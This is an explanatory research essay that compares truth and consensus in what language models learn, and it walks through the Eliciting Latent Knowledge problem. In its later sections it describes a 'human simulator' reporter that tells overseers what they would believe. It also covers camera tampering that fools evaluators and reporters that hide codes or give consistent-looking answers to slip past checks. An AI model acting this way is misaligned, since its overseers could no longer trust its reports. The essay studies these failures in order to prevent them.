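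### A thousand claims and twenty speakers

The same method of counting works for assertions. Suppose there are 1,000 claims, each equally likely to be true or false, and 20 speakers who say whether each claim is true. Each speaker is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others.

Several assumptions keep the arithmetic simple. The receiver already knows which speaker is answering which question, so the message doesn't need to identify them. Both sides know the error rates and share an ideal code that can use a fraction of a bit on average. A model with a shared variable encodes that variable's value for every claim. The least realistic assumption is that claims are true or false independently of one another.

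For the assertion-only model, every answer is a coin toss, so the 20,000 answers cost 20,000 bits.

A model with one shared variable per claim uses one bit for each of the 1,000 shared values. Each answer can then be encoded by whether the speaker departed from the shared value, which takes −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or about 0.469 bits, on average. The total is 1,000 + 20,000 × 0.469 = 10,380 bits, plus a relatively small number to describe the model itself. By a standard approximation, storing a separate error rate for every speaker would add about 100 bits.

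The shared variable takes one bit per claim and saves 0.531 bits per report, so it gives a shorter encoding than the assertion-only model once a claim has more than about 1.9 reports, which in practice means two people answering the same question. Web text repeats popular claims thousands of times, so a list of separate assertions is not competitive for them. It might still be competitive for claims that only one person ever makes.

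So far the speakers' errors have been independent, so the consensus equals the truth and the shared variable could be either. Now suppose all the speakers share an error on 5% of the claims. The usual answer is then false on those 50 claims, and individual speakers still depart from it 10% of the time. The consensus variable predicts the reports as well as before, and the total is still 10,380 bits. A truth-and-report model must encode both the truth of each claim and whether the speakers share an error about it. Encoding the shared errors takes −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95, or about 0.286 bits per claim. This brings the total to 10,666 bits, but the extra 286 bits do not improve the prediction of any report.

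The truth variable has something to predict if the data also include instrument readings that are wrong 5% of the time, independently of the speakers and of each other. A model that has the truth can encode each reading in 0.286 bits. A reading disagrees with the consensus 9.5% of the time, either because the consensus is wrong and the reading right (0.05 × 0.95) or the other way round (0.95 × 0.05), so a model that has only the consensus needs 0.453 bits per reading. The truth variable therefore saves about 0.167 bits per reading, which offsets the bits needed to encode it at about 1.7 readings per claim.

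| Readings per claim | Assertion-only model | Consensus variable | Truth-and-report model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 bits | 10,380 bits | 10,666 bits |
| 1 | 21,000 bits | 10,833 bits | 10,953 bits |
| 2 | 22,000 bits | 11,286 bits | 11,239 bits |
| 5 | 25,000 bits | 12,645 bits | 12,098 bits |

Consensus is the serious alternative to truth. Using either as a shared variable takes thousands fewer bits than listing the assertions, but at two readings per claim the two differ by only 47 bits, less than half a percent of the total. An argument that a model must represent truth because truth compresses what people say must therefore show that truth does this better than consensus, which provides most of the same compression.

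Whether representing the truth saves bits overall depends on how many fact-dependent reports there are for each claim, not just on the total amount of data. With the coloured digits, every extra picture increased the number of bits the shortcut wasted. Here, another thousand schoolbooks add the same number of bits to both models, and another thousand claims with the same mix of evidence increase the bits spent on representing the truth and the bits saved by it in the same proportion. A learner could also represent the truth only for claims with enough fact-dependent reports, such as the boiling points of common liquids, and use the consensus for the rest.

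Changing the rate of shared error makes little difference. The truth variable breaks even at 2.2 readings per claim if the speakers err together on 1% of claims, and at 1.5 if they err together on 20%. The reliability of the readings matters more. If the readings are wrong 20% of the time, the variable needs about five per claim to break even. Few documents are as reliable about the facts as a good instrument, so for many subjects the right figure is probably closer to five.

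The requirement to state every value also puts the truth-and-report model at a disadvantage. A more efficient code would average over the two possible truth values instead of committing to one. Apart from the slightly longer statement of the model itself, the truth-and-report model would then need no more bits than the consensus model with no readings or one, and fewer from the second reading on. But without readings, the model can add only that the consensus has a 95% chance of being true. Its truth variable takes no extra bits to encode because it contains no information about which 5% of claims are the misconceptions.

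A consensus model might instead add a second consensus variable, for what instruments generally show. In this example, that variable has the same values as the truth and takes the same 0.286 bits per claim. Separate variables for thermometers, telescopes and radar would take three times as many bits unless the model linked them, in which case the link would effectively be a truth variable.

### Does description length decide what networks learn?

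The training loss contains only the second part of the two-part code, and nothing else in ordinary training penalizes a network for the number of bits needed to describe it. Weight decay, a common penalty, discourages large weights, but a small weight can hold as much information as a large one.

Limited capacity is one reason a network might still economise. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-family models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. The models trained for the paper memorised individual examples until that capacity was full, then memorised less as they began to generalise. At that rate, the 286 extra bits in the worked example would take up about 80 parameters, a negligible share of a model with billions. But human writing contains an enormous number of claims, and the same parameters also have to hold grammar,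 programming languages and everything else the model learns.

Measuring in bits is also useful because a code's length can account for the model without anyone writing the model down. In prequential coding, the sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender uses the current network's predictions to encode each label, and both sides then train on that label. At the end, the receiver has all the labels and the same trained network as the sender, although the sender never transmitted any weights. The bits used beyond what the final network would have needed to encode the labels measure how much the network had to learn. Marty and colleagues used this method to measure their features in bits.

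Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) examine such a measure in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. They compare the number of bits needed to encode the labels during training with the number the final network would need for new examples. Random labels give a result near zero, because a network that memorises them has learned nothing that helps with new examples. But a single example can remove many bits of uncertainty about the underlying rule if it distinguishes between many candidates. So a few very informative documents might do more to establish a truth variable than the averages in the worked example suggest.

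In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove that when a network fits its training data almost perfectly, a similar quantity, measured from the training run alone, bounds the description length of the trained weights. On two image datasets, this quantity correlated above 0.9 with how much worse networks did on new images than on their training images. They note that two-part codes are generally not the most efficient, and that for a neural network the result depends on how precisely the weights are written down.

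*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) defines description length for a network using a two-part code, which gives shorter descriptions to functions that fill more of the space of possible weights. Simple functions were common in the random networks of Valle Pérez and colleagues because they fill more of this space. The space depends on the network's design, so a difference of 286 bits on paper could be larger, smaller or reversed in a real transformer.

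There is also evidence that ordinary training does not favour short descriptions, even when it starts from a short solution. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, started from small networks that already solved a task perfectly and tested whether further optimisation would preserve them. One task was to predict strings of correctly matched parentheses, for which the perfect network takes 113 bits to describe. An evolutionary search that minimised description length stayed at 113 bits. A search with a standard penalty on squared weights ended at 1,140 bits, with a loss on test strings 10.7% above the best possible. Gradient descent also moved away from perfect solutions on the three tasks where the researchers could test it. The networks changed because they could then fit accidents of a small training sample slightly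 better. Language models have far more data and usually see each document only a few times, so they probably have less opportunity to fit such accidents. In another experiment, Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, found that lengthening a false rule did not strengthen models' preference for the correct answer.

A learner that did minimise description length could still get the wrong rule. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, give the example of learning which strings consist of some zeros followed by an equal number of ones. If the training data contains only strings of up to four digits, the only correct ones are 01 and 0011, and listing those two may take fewer bits than stating the rule. They also trained transformers to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. One version could read all its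 previous working, and the other had access only to the current subproblem. Both were almost perfect on lengths they had trained on. When the working was 25% to 50% longer than anything in training, the first version's accuracy fell to 24.5%, while the second's stayed at 99.3%. Access to the full working allows rules that are shorter than the intended one and fit the training data just as well. For a model trained on schoolbooks, following the consensus would be one such rule.

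These results support using bit counts to compare representations when the differences are large. The gap of more than 9,000 bits between representing assertions separately and using a shared variable should remain under most changes to the code or the network, but the 47-bit gap between consensus and truth could easily reverse.

### Do speakers err independently?

The first half of the worked example assumed that speakers make errors independently of one another. The Dawid–Skene model makes the same assumption, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls a simplification that has proved very useful. The second half of the example allowed a shared error on 5% of claims, and data from the web suggest that this figure is not too high.

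Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, collected data from 55 websites about stocks and 38 about flights, two subjects on which they expected sources to be accurate. The sites gave more than one value for 70% of the items. A majority of sources supplied the correct value in only 70% of cases, and in over 10% the correct value was not even the most common one. They traced nearly half of the inconsistencies to ambiguity and another fifth to out-of-date data, so not all of them were errors in the ordinary sense. For stocks, they determined the correct value by a vote among five popular financial sites. A mistake shared by most of those five would have counted as the truth, so the study may understate shared error.

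Some of the sites were copying from one another, often on low-quality data. *Data Fusion* (2015) explains how to detect this. Two sources that agree on true values may both be right, but independent sources rarely make the same mistake, so many shared false values suggest copying. Once a model knows the original report and who copies from whom, a copied report takes almost no extra bits to encode. Both the consensus model and the truth-and-report model can save bits this way. But to detect copying from shared mistakes, a model needs an estimate of which values are false, and a consensus variable alone does not provide one.

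Extra speakers add less information when their errors are correlated. If k speakers' errors have an average pairwise correlation of φ, the speakers are worth about k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent ones. In the worked example with shared errors, φ is about 0.25, so the 20 speakers are worth about 3.5 independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models that judged whether one sentence follows from another, and found that they were worth 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, compared with less than 0.1% if their errors had been independent. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, but would have been right about 94% of the time with independent errors. The Dawid–Skene method did slightly worse than the majority vote.

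By the same measure, panels of human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges. That comparison probably favors the humans, because Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 human annotators as the right one, so a misconception shared by most of them would have counted as correct.

Other studies also find that language models tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of benchmarks and 60% on another, and that more accurate models agree more. On questions about Colombian law, models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was correct, but their majority vote was correct on only 84.3%, compared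 with 90.5% for the best single model. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. These results matter for training data to the extent that language models now write it, because adding machine-written text to a corpus adds few independent speakers.

The break-even point for a truth variable barely moves with the rate of shared error, so the variable can still be worth representing when errors are correlated. But correlated errors make it more important to have reports whose errors are unrelated to everyone else's. A newspaper article based on an encyclopaedia entry is a second report but not a separate reading. If a supposed reading repeats the speakers' shared error, the consensus predicts it as well as the truth does, so a truth variable gives no advantage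 in predicting it.

### Does one fact help to predict many claims?

The worked example treated the truth of each claim as a separate coin toss, but real facts depend on one another. For example, a human eye can distinguish details about one arcminute apart, which is roughly 110 kilometres at the distance of the Moon. This limit determines whether an astronaut there could pick out the Great Wall, the pyramids, an airport or a motorway. What people say about each of these can still vary separately, because a cartoon may make one of them famous and leave out the rest.

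Dependence of this kind can reverse the result in the table. Suppose that the 1,000 claims all follow from 50 independent yes-or-no facts. Stating the truth then takes 50 bits instead of 1,000. Stating the shared errors still takes 286, so the truth-and-report model needs 336 bits before it describes the individual speakers, while a consensus model that treats its values as unrelated needs 1,000. The truth-and-report model therefore needs 664 fewer bits, even with no instrument readings. Without readings, it needs fewer bits whenever stating the facts takes less than about 0.71 bits per claim. A consensus model could close the gap by encoding the pattern that most of its values follow and listing the exceptions, but it would then be encoding the truth and the shared errors.

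The Scientist AI proposal by Bengio and colleagues relies on this sort of argument, that facts constrain one another while speakers can contradict each other. The stock data that Li and colleagues studied provide a small example. A company's market capitalisation is its share price multiplied by its number of shares, so anyone who knows those two figures can calculate the third. Yet the websites gave an average of more than six different values for it, partly because they defined it differently or updated it at different times.

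In the example, there is a saving only if the rules that derive the 1,000 claims from the 50 facts take fewer than 664 bits to state. The rule for visibility is one line of trigonometry and applies to any number of objects. Rules for working out a drug's safety from facts about chemistry would take far more bits, and training can miss even a short rule, as it can with parity. It may be easier for a network to store the usual answer about a drug than to learn how to derive the right one.

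False beliefs can also depend on one another. For centuries, European medicine explained fevers, diets and temperaments by the balance of four humours, deriving many claims from a few principles. Where everyone accepts such a theory, its errors follow from principles that may be as short to state as the correct ones, so a learner need not store each error as a separate exception to the truth. Adding the correct principles would lengthen the description without improving the prediction of any text that repeats the theory. A learner trained only on such medical books would save no bits by representing anything else, unless the books also recorded which patients recovered.

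## The human simulator and the direct translator

Training a model to answer questions could lead to collapse by disuse, in which the model represents the truth but answers with what people would say. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* and looked for a preference, such as one for simple or fast answers, that would reliably prevent it. They found several that might help, but none that would work in every case.

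### The guarded diamond

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building that contains a diamond, a camera and many devices for stopping thieves. People don't know how to operate the devices, so an AI does it for them. The AI's main part is a predictor, a network that forecasts what the camera will show next, given the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions. The AI looks for actions that lead to forecasts people would rate highly.

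Some forecasts look good even though the diamond has been stolen. A thief might swap the diamond for a fake, or put a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still in place. The predictor presumably has to represent the swap or the screen to forecast the video correctly, because that determines what the camera shows, but the people rating the video see only what looks like the real diamond.

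So the designers add a reporter, a part meant to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" using the predictor's internal state. They train it on cases where people can be sure of the answer, for example because a weak AI is operating the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope it will still answer correctly when the tampering is too clever for anyone to see.

At least two reporters would do perfectly in training. The direct translator reads the answer from the predictor's own model of the situation. The human simulator infers what a person who saw the same video and actions would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers match on every training question because people were right about all of them, but differ when people would be fooled, which is when a reporter is most needed.

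If the people labelling the answers make mistakes, the simulator fits the labels better than the translator, because it copies the mistakes. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume perfect labels, so that only the learner's inductive bias determines which of the two it learns.

### What each reporter computes

To make the difference precise, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" assumes that both the predictor and the person reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, called nodes, with arrows showing which depend on which. It also gives the probability of each value of a node, given the values of the nodes that point to it. A node can be as general as "the diamond is in the room" or as specific as the voltage on one wire. Inference means fixing the nodes whose values are known and calculating probabilities for the rest.

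The predictor fixes the first part of the video and the actions, infers everything else, and reads off the second part. A person has a different and probably much smaller net. She sees both parts of the video and the actions, infers the rest, and answers from the nodes the question is about.

The direct translator calculates the values of the person's nodes from the predictor's nodes. Suppose the person has one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor has a node for what is at each point in space. The translator searches these points for the diamond and checks which of the person's options covers its location.

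The human simulator takes only the actions and the two parts of the video from the predictor, then runs the person's inference on them. If the thief has put up a screen, the predictor's nodes for the screen and the stolen diamond affect the answer only through the video they produce. The simulator finds the explanation a person would find most probable, which is that the diamond is still there.

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") argues that the human simulator is a problem because it is one example of a reporter that learns to reason for itself instead of looking at the predictor, not because it wants to look good to people. Such a reporter has been trained only on questions that people can answer, so there is no reason to expect it to do well on harder ones.

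Better training questions can rule out some simulators. For example, a person could operate the vault, try to fool other people who are watching, and then label the video herself. If she exploits one of a hundred software flaws, an observer may check three others and conclude that nobody tampered with anything. A simulator of that observer would then answer incorrectly in training. A simulator that checked all hundred flaws would answer correctly, but it would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

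AI assistants could teach people some of that physics. The simulator could then imitate a person who had learned everything the assistants could teach her. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this person would always understand what the predictor had learned, since training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less compute than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. They therefore turned from the data to the learner's inductive bias.

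### Which reporter has the shorter description?

A designer can express a preference by adding a penalty, or regularizer, to the loss:

total loss = question-answering loss + λ × penalty

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. If both reporters answer every training question correctly, the one with the smaller penalty wins. The case for penalizing description length has four premises:

1. Both reporters fit the training answers equally well.
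2. The simulator has to state the whole human model, including how the concepts depend on one another, because even a question about one diamond requires inference from everything the person sees. It also has to state how to do the inference and where to find the video in the predictor.
3. The translator can leave out how the concepts depend on one another, because the predictor has already worked out what happened. It needs only a mapping from the predictor's nodes to each human concept.
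4. These mappings take fewer bits to state than the human model does.

As an invented example, suppose a person has 1,000 concepts and it takes 200 bits to state how each depends on the others. The inference procedure and the location of the video take another 20,000 bits, so the simulator needs 220,000 bits in total. If each concept's mapping takes 100 bits, the translator needs only 100,000, and the penalty selects the translator.

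The fourth premise is the weak one. The simulator's 220,000 bits depend on the person and hardly depend on the predictor, but the size of the translator's mappings depends on how the predictor represents the world. If a larger predictor uses concepts so unlike ours that each mapping takes 1,000 bits, the translator needs a million bits and the simulator is simpler.

Christiano and colleagues give an example of this using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are, and all other cells die or stay dead. In their version, the predictor tracks every cell, while people see only counts of live cells and think in terms of objects, such as one that moves diagonally. The translator has to specify the exact pattern of cells for each object. A glider, a small moving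 pattern, fits in a three-by-three box, so specifying it takes at most nine bits. A pattern that fills a 1,000-by-1,000 box could take a million bits, yet a person might still describe it as something that moves in a straight line.

Asking the reporter fewer questions favors the translator. If the reporter has to answer only one question, which involves three concepts, the translator needs three mappings, while the simulator still needs the whole human model. With the numbers above, the translator would be simpler as long as each mapping took fewer than about 73,000 bits. But Christiano and colleagues see no obvious upper limit on the length of a mapping, so for a sufficiently strange predictor the simulator would be simpler even with only one question.

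One reply is that the simulator's complexity isn't fixed. It has to imitate a person who has learned as much as her AI assistants can teach her, and the resources that train a larger predictor would also train better assistants. The simulated person would then know more, so simulating her would take more bits. But there may be a limit to how complex people's understanding can become, even with help, while nothing similar clearly limits the predictor. Also, if the assistants share most of their parameters with the predictor, the simulator may be able to use what they have learned without encoding it again. The Alignment Research Center published the original problem, and its *ELK prize results* (2022) accepts that an imitation of the best-assisted person might be too slow or complex to be learned, or might even be right about everything. But nobody had given an argument that it would be.

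Christiano and colleagues mention weight decay among the standard penalties, but Abudy and colleagues found that it can drive networks away from short solutions. Training with weight decay could therefore produce the human simulator even if the direct translator had the shorter description.

### When the predictor already models people

The second premise, that the simulator has to specify the whole human model, is doubtful for a language model. A network trained on human writing has already learned much about what people believe and how they express it. A reporter attached to that network could use this knowledge and would then need to specify only where to find it. Christiano and colleagues think such reuse is almost inevitable if the predictor and reporter are trained together. They leave it out of their main examples because a simulator that builds its own human model requires fewer assumptions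 and, they expect, is harder to prevent.

Reuse is the more relevant case for what language models learn. It removes most of the simulator's added complexity, and with it most of the reason to expect a complexity penalty to favour translation. But the translator may be simple too. A network that has learned from sentences about diamonds, vaults and thieves may well represent them roughly as people do, in which case the mappings would be short. Christiano and colleagues consider this possible, but think it equally possible that some of the computation in large language models has no short explanation in human terms.

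If both reporters have short descriptions, a difference in description length is unlikely to determine which one training produces. The outcome might depend instead on how easily training can extract the variable each reporter uses, since ease of extraction predicted which feature a model would use in earlier fine-tuning experiments. A variable for what people would say has an advantage here, because a language model needs something like it to predict nearly every document.

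### Which reporter is faster?

The simulator has to do inference in the person's whole net to answer a single question, while the translator only looks up what the predictor has already inferred. So a designer might penalize computation time instead of description length.

At first this seems to fail in the same way. If the predictor has 10¹³ nodes, the translator may have to check a great many to answer almost any question, and in the Game of Life it has to check every cell of a large object. But inference in the person's net takes the same time however large the predictor is.

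But the amount of work in the person's inference can vary, because she usually can't do it perfectly. Decrypting a message, for example, could take longer than anyone has. A simulator has to do the best inference it can in the time available, and it needs more time to give better answers. The translator starts from inference that the predictor has to do anyway, and a larger predictor does more of it. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues found the speed penalty much more hopeful than the ideas they had considered earlier.

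Favoring the fastest reporter still has a counterexample, because the training questions may not require difficult inference. If a person can see at a glance where the diamond is, a simulator can work it out quickly too. Adding encrypted messages won't help if neither reporter can decrypt them. The designers need correctly answered questions that are hard to answer from the video but easy for anyone who knows what happened. Translation also has to save more time than any other change to the simulator would. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that some clever dataset meets these conditions. They would also accept a weaker result, in which the fastest reporter contains a translator as one of its parts, because they hope other methods could then extract it.

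*Musings on the Speed Prior* presents both sides and leans toward the sceptics. Its main objection is that a strong enough preference for speed selects a lookup table, a stored list of the training answers that is very fast to read but useless for new questions. To rule this out, the designer must also penalize description length, and then a translator with very long mappings can again lose to the human simulator.

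The essay also describes a fast model that generalizes badly. In its example, bouncing balls in a box collide only with near neighbours during training. The simplest model checks every pair of balls for a collision. A faster one checks only neighbours, and its predictions fail as soon as the balls mix.

One possible solution is to penalize circuit size, the number of logic gates needed to compute an answer. The number of gates measures computation and is also a kind of description length, so it sets a balance between speed and simplicity without anyone having to choose one. The essay finds no clear reason why this balance should favour translation, but no strong reason against it either.

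### Late variables and suspicious patterns

Christiano and colleagues also tried to distinguish the two reporters by where they get their information. The predictor first computes the events, then the video that will show them. A simulator needs the finished video, but a translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the thief took the diamond. A designer could therefore favor the translator by penalizing the reporter for all the computation needed to produce the variables it reads.

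This fails because the predictor may determine what people will believe before it determines what is true. Suppose a thief first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the tampering has succeeded, it is certain that people will think the diamond is safe, but not yet certain that the thief will take it. A reporter that favors early answers can answer "safe" at that point. It may have learned to do this in training, where what people would believe always gave as good an answer as what was true.

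Another idea is to compare answers across many situations, since a simulator's answers may each be plausible but form a strange pattern together. Suppose a thief will take the diamond unless the vault stops him. When the vault's AI repeatedly accesses a certain memory location, the predictor gives a 49% chance that this corrupts the camera so that the diamond looks safe, and a 1% chance that the vault stops the thief. A person who doesn't understand what the memory access does gives each of these a 1% chance.

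The predictor then forecasts a safe-looking diamond about half the time. A person who sees one considers tampering and a successful defence equally good explanations. So across many such cases, the simulator reports tampering about 25% of the time and a successful defence about 25% of the time. It hardly ever reports both, though independent events with those frequencies would occur together about 6% of the time. The translator reports tampering 49% of the time and a successful defence 1% of the time, without this negative correlation. A penalty on unexplained negative correlations would therefore count against the simulator.

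But a more elaborate simulator could look for these correlations and adjust its answers to remove them. To do so, it has to find where people's expectations are wrong, which seems to require running the predictor many times. That would take a lot of computation if the predictor were a trillion times the size of the human model. However, a model only twice the size of the human one might reveal enough of the errors, and running it would take almost no computation by comparison. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight" and think it quite possible that some consistency check would make translation the strategy that needs the least computation.

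### Reporters that fit only one predictor

A translator works with only one predictor. One that checks whether the diamond is in the room by testing whether the 38th and 187th nodes are equal will give nonsense when attached to a predictor whose nodes mean something else. A simulator works with any predictor that represents the video the same way. So a designer could penalize reporters for working with many predictors.

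Someone who already knows how people think could learn a lot about the predictor from a list of mappings from its nodes to human concepts. The bits that specify the translator could therefore also help specify the predictor. The predictor and translator together might then take fewer bits than the predictor and a simulator, even if the translator alone takes more than the simulator alone.

A simulator can avoid the penalty by storing a description of the right predictor and giving nonsense answers when attached to any other. This takes few extra bits if the predictor has a short description, as the Game of Life does because its enormous number of cells all follow the same handful of rules. A version that stores only the predictor's size, and gives nonsense answers for anything smaller, takes even fewer bits.

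The circuit distillation prior, a proposal from 2022, tries to close this loophole. It assumes that the reporter's answers pass some set of consistency checks, and then compares reporters by a score that is roughly

gates in the reporter − gates in the smallest predictor that would still make it answer the training questions correctly

The lowest score wins. A translator does little inference of its own, so it needs the whole predictor. A simulator needs only the part that models people. If c stands for the number of gates, the translator wins when

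c(translator) < c(simulator) + c(predictor) − c(the predictor's model of people)

Suppose a predictor has 1,000 gates, 100 of which model people, and a simulator has 50 gates. The simulator's score is 50 − 100, or −50. The translator can use up to 949 gates and still win under this score, whereas it would have to use fewer than 50 under a plain penalty on circuit size. This 900-gate advantage comes from the part of the predictor that doesn't model people.

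Storing a description of the predictor no longer helps the simulator. Each gate the simulator checks makes the smallest workable predictor one gate larger, which lowers the score by one, but the check takes at least one gate, which raises it by at least one. To gain anything, a simulator would need to recognise the predictor without inspecting most of its gates. No one has ruled out a method for doing this, though it would have to meet demanding conditions.

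The original objection remains in a weaker form. If the translator needs 2,000 gates, its score is 1,000 and the simulator still scores better. The score favors the translator by an amount that depends on the predictor's size, and the predictor may not be large compared with the mappings. Such cases may be rarer when counting gates rather than bits of description, because a circuit that applies one short rule to a million cells needs gates for each cell. The proposal also leaves open how to train a real network with this score.

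### The prize proposals

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. A proposal could win by handling every counterexample published so far, and the organisers then looked for new ones.

Several entries proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state, because a simulator gives the same answer in two situations that look identical on video, while a translator can give different answers. The counterexample is a simulator that uses the predictor's state as a random seed, an arbitrary number that determines a random choice. If a person who saw the video would be 90% sure that the diamond was safe, this reporter answers "safe" in 90% of such cases and "stolen" in the rest, choosing between them based on meaningless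 details of the predictor's state. Its answers vary with the predictor's state, as the reward requires, but the variation is unrelated to what happened to the diamond.

Testing whether a language model's answers depend on its internal state isn't enough to show that the model is translating that state, though translation does require such dependence.

Four of the other proposals and their counterexamples were:

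| Proposal | Why it might favour translation | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that help a second AI, for example to guess the predictor's state | The truth is useful information in a simple form | The reporter hides a code in details that people can't check |
| Require similar answers for similar predictor states | A simulator's answer changes abruptly once a screen goes up too fast for the camera to catch | The predictor might store facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change with a large effect |
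| Compress the predictor's state so that nobody can recover the video from it | A simulator needs the video | The compressed state records what a person would believe after seeing the video |
| Alter the predictor's state until one answer changes, rerun the predictor and check the other answers | Sensible consequences should follow only if the reporter reads the right variables | The reporter treats a tiny alteration as a signal to simulate a person imagining the change |

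Another proposal was to train a series of predictors, each slightly more complex than the last, and a reporter for each. Translation might be the simplest way to answer questions about the first predictor's knowledge, and updating the translator slightly at each step might always be easier than switching to simulation. The Alignment Research Center connects this with a common view among machine learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because it needs only small updates.

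Translation is harder if the predictor acquires a new way of predicting, such as tracking gliders as well as cells. The predictor can introduce the new method gradually by giving it little weight at first, but the translator needs a complete set of new mappings immediately. Adding a simulator for the new method may be easier. This would produce a mixed reporter, which translates what the predictor represents in the old way and simulates people for the rest. The earlier bit counts gave a similar result, since the model that needed the fewest bits might represent the truth about some claims and the consensus about others.

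Other entries proposed training the reporter on answers from a series of increasingly careful evaluators, in the hope that it would extrapolate to the truth. The reporter might instead learn to imitate an evaluator somewhat more careful than any in training, who can still be fooled. Labelling each answer with how careful the evaluator was makes this mistake less likely. But a model that learns what kind of answer goes with each label has no clear basis for answering under a label that could never have occurred in its training data.

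*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. It describes the problem using the same two reporters. During training, it conditions a model on a range of levels of oversight, with the aim of drawing on the model's knowledge of an ideal evaluator in deployment. The objection from 2022 seems to apply too, since no training example can come from an ideal evaluator. How much it matters depends on whether the model has learned what improvements in evaluation have in common across levels, which only experiments can determine.

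### Worst cases and typical cases

These counterexamples come from a research process in which one person proposes a training method and another tries to describe a situation where it would produce a bad reporter. The situation only has to be possible, even if it is unlikely. Christiano and colleagues use this standard because they worry that a method that works on today's systems could fail soon after AI surpasses people, perhaps with little warning. They concede that some of their cases are unrealistic, such as a predictor that reasons about people in a room through ever lower levels of physics.

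They showed that no penalty they examined is safe in the worst case. For each one, they could either describe a predictor and a set of training questions for which a simulator would do at least as well as the translator, or argue that such a case probably exists. They did not prove that every possible penalty must fail, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. They also did not estimate how often ordinary training produces each reporter, but they thought it plausible that translating would be the most natural way for a network to answer.

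A theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* formally supports part of the argument. The paper models training as a causal graph that includes the system's answers, the evaluator's judgments and the reward. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other conditions, as an engineer might label ordinary code correctly and miss a subtle bug planted to fool her. Then any training method that doesn't favor some systems over others when all perform optimally in training may produce one that simulates the evaluator. The paper applies this result to agents and to systems that only answer questions, including the Scientist AI.

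The theorem assumes that training is indifferent among perfect fits. A learner with a simplicity bias prefers some perfect fits to others, so the theorem can't be used to predict what such a learner will do. The theorem also assumes that the evaluator and the system describe the world with the same variables, which removes the mismatch that made translation difficult in the 2021 examples. It shows that correct answers in training are not enough to guarantee an honest system, but a network's own biases might still make it honest, depending on what they are.

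Christiano and colleagues suggested that, if they had a powerful AI and little time to prepare, they would train many different reporters and treat an action as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a related approach, ensembles, along with other methods for steering models on tasks too hard for people to supervise. They used datasets built around three difficulties that such methods would realistically face. Ensembles sometimes did better than the alternatives, as did combinations of methods that use no labels with methods that learn from easy questions, but nothing they tried performed reliably on all three.

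## Whether models trained on flawed labels copy the labeller

Researchers who study shortcuts and those who study reporters both ask which of two solutions is simpler, but they measure simplicity from different starting points. A network in a shortcut experiment usually begins with random weights, so a feature's complexity includes every step needed to compute it from the input. A reporter starts from a predictor that has already computed a great deal, so only the computation that training has to add counts. A feature that takes many steps to compute from the input can therefore require almost no extra computation in a reporter, if the predictor already computes it.

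Fine-tuning a language model on human answers is closer to the reporter's case, except that the network has already learned to predict what people write and some labels are wrong.

| | Shortcut experiments | Reporter for the SmartVault | Language model fine-tuned on human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is given | Raw input and, usually, an untrained network | A predictor that already models the vault | A network that already predicts human writing |
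| What training must learn | The feature itself | A translation of the predictor's state, or a model of a person | Which existing variable to answer from |
| Errors in the labels | None, or mostly random noise | None, by assumption | Some, many of them shared |
| Which sense of "simple" applies | How easily a network learns the feature from the input | Description length or computing time of the added part | How easily training can extract a variable that the network already has |

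### The cost of a pointer

A simulator that reuses what a language model has learned about people needs only a pointer to the right variable. In a network with 80 layers of 8,192 units each, naming a single unit takes about 19 bits. If reading the variable requires a 4-bit weight for every unit in a layer, the pointer takes about 33,000 bits, still much less than the 220,000 bits of the self-contained simulator in the earlier example.

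Some abilities seem to take few bits to unlock. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. *Bits That Count* finds that a few bits in a single example can unlock much of a model's best performance if the model already has the ability, and that teaching a new ability looks measurably different. It uses excess description length, which Donoway and colleagues developed partly to distinguish these two cases. Both results are about skill at tasks, though, and don't show how many bits it takes to pick out a variable for human belief.

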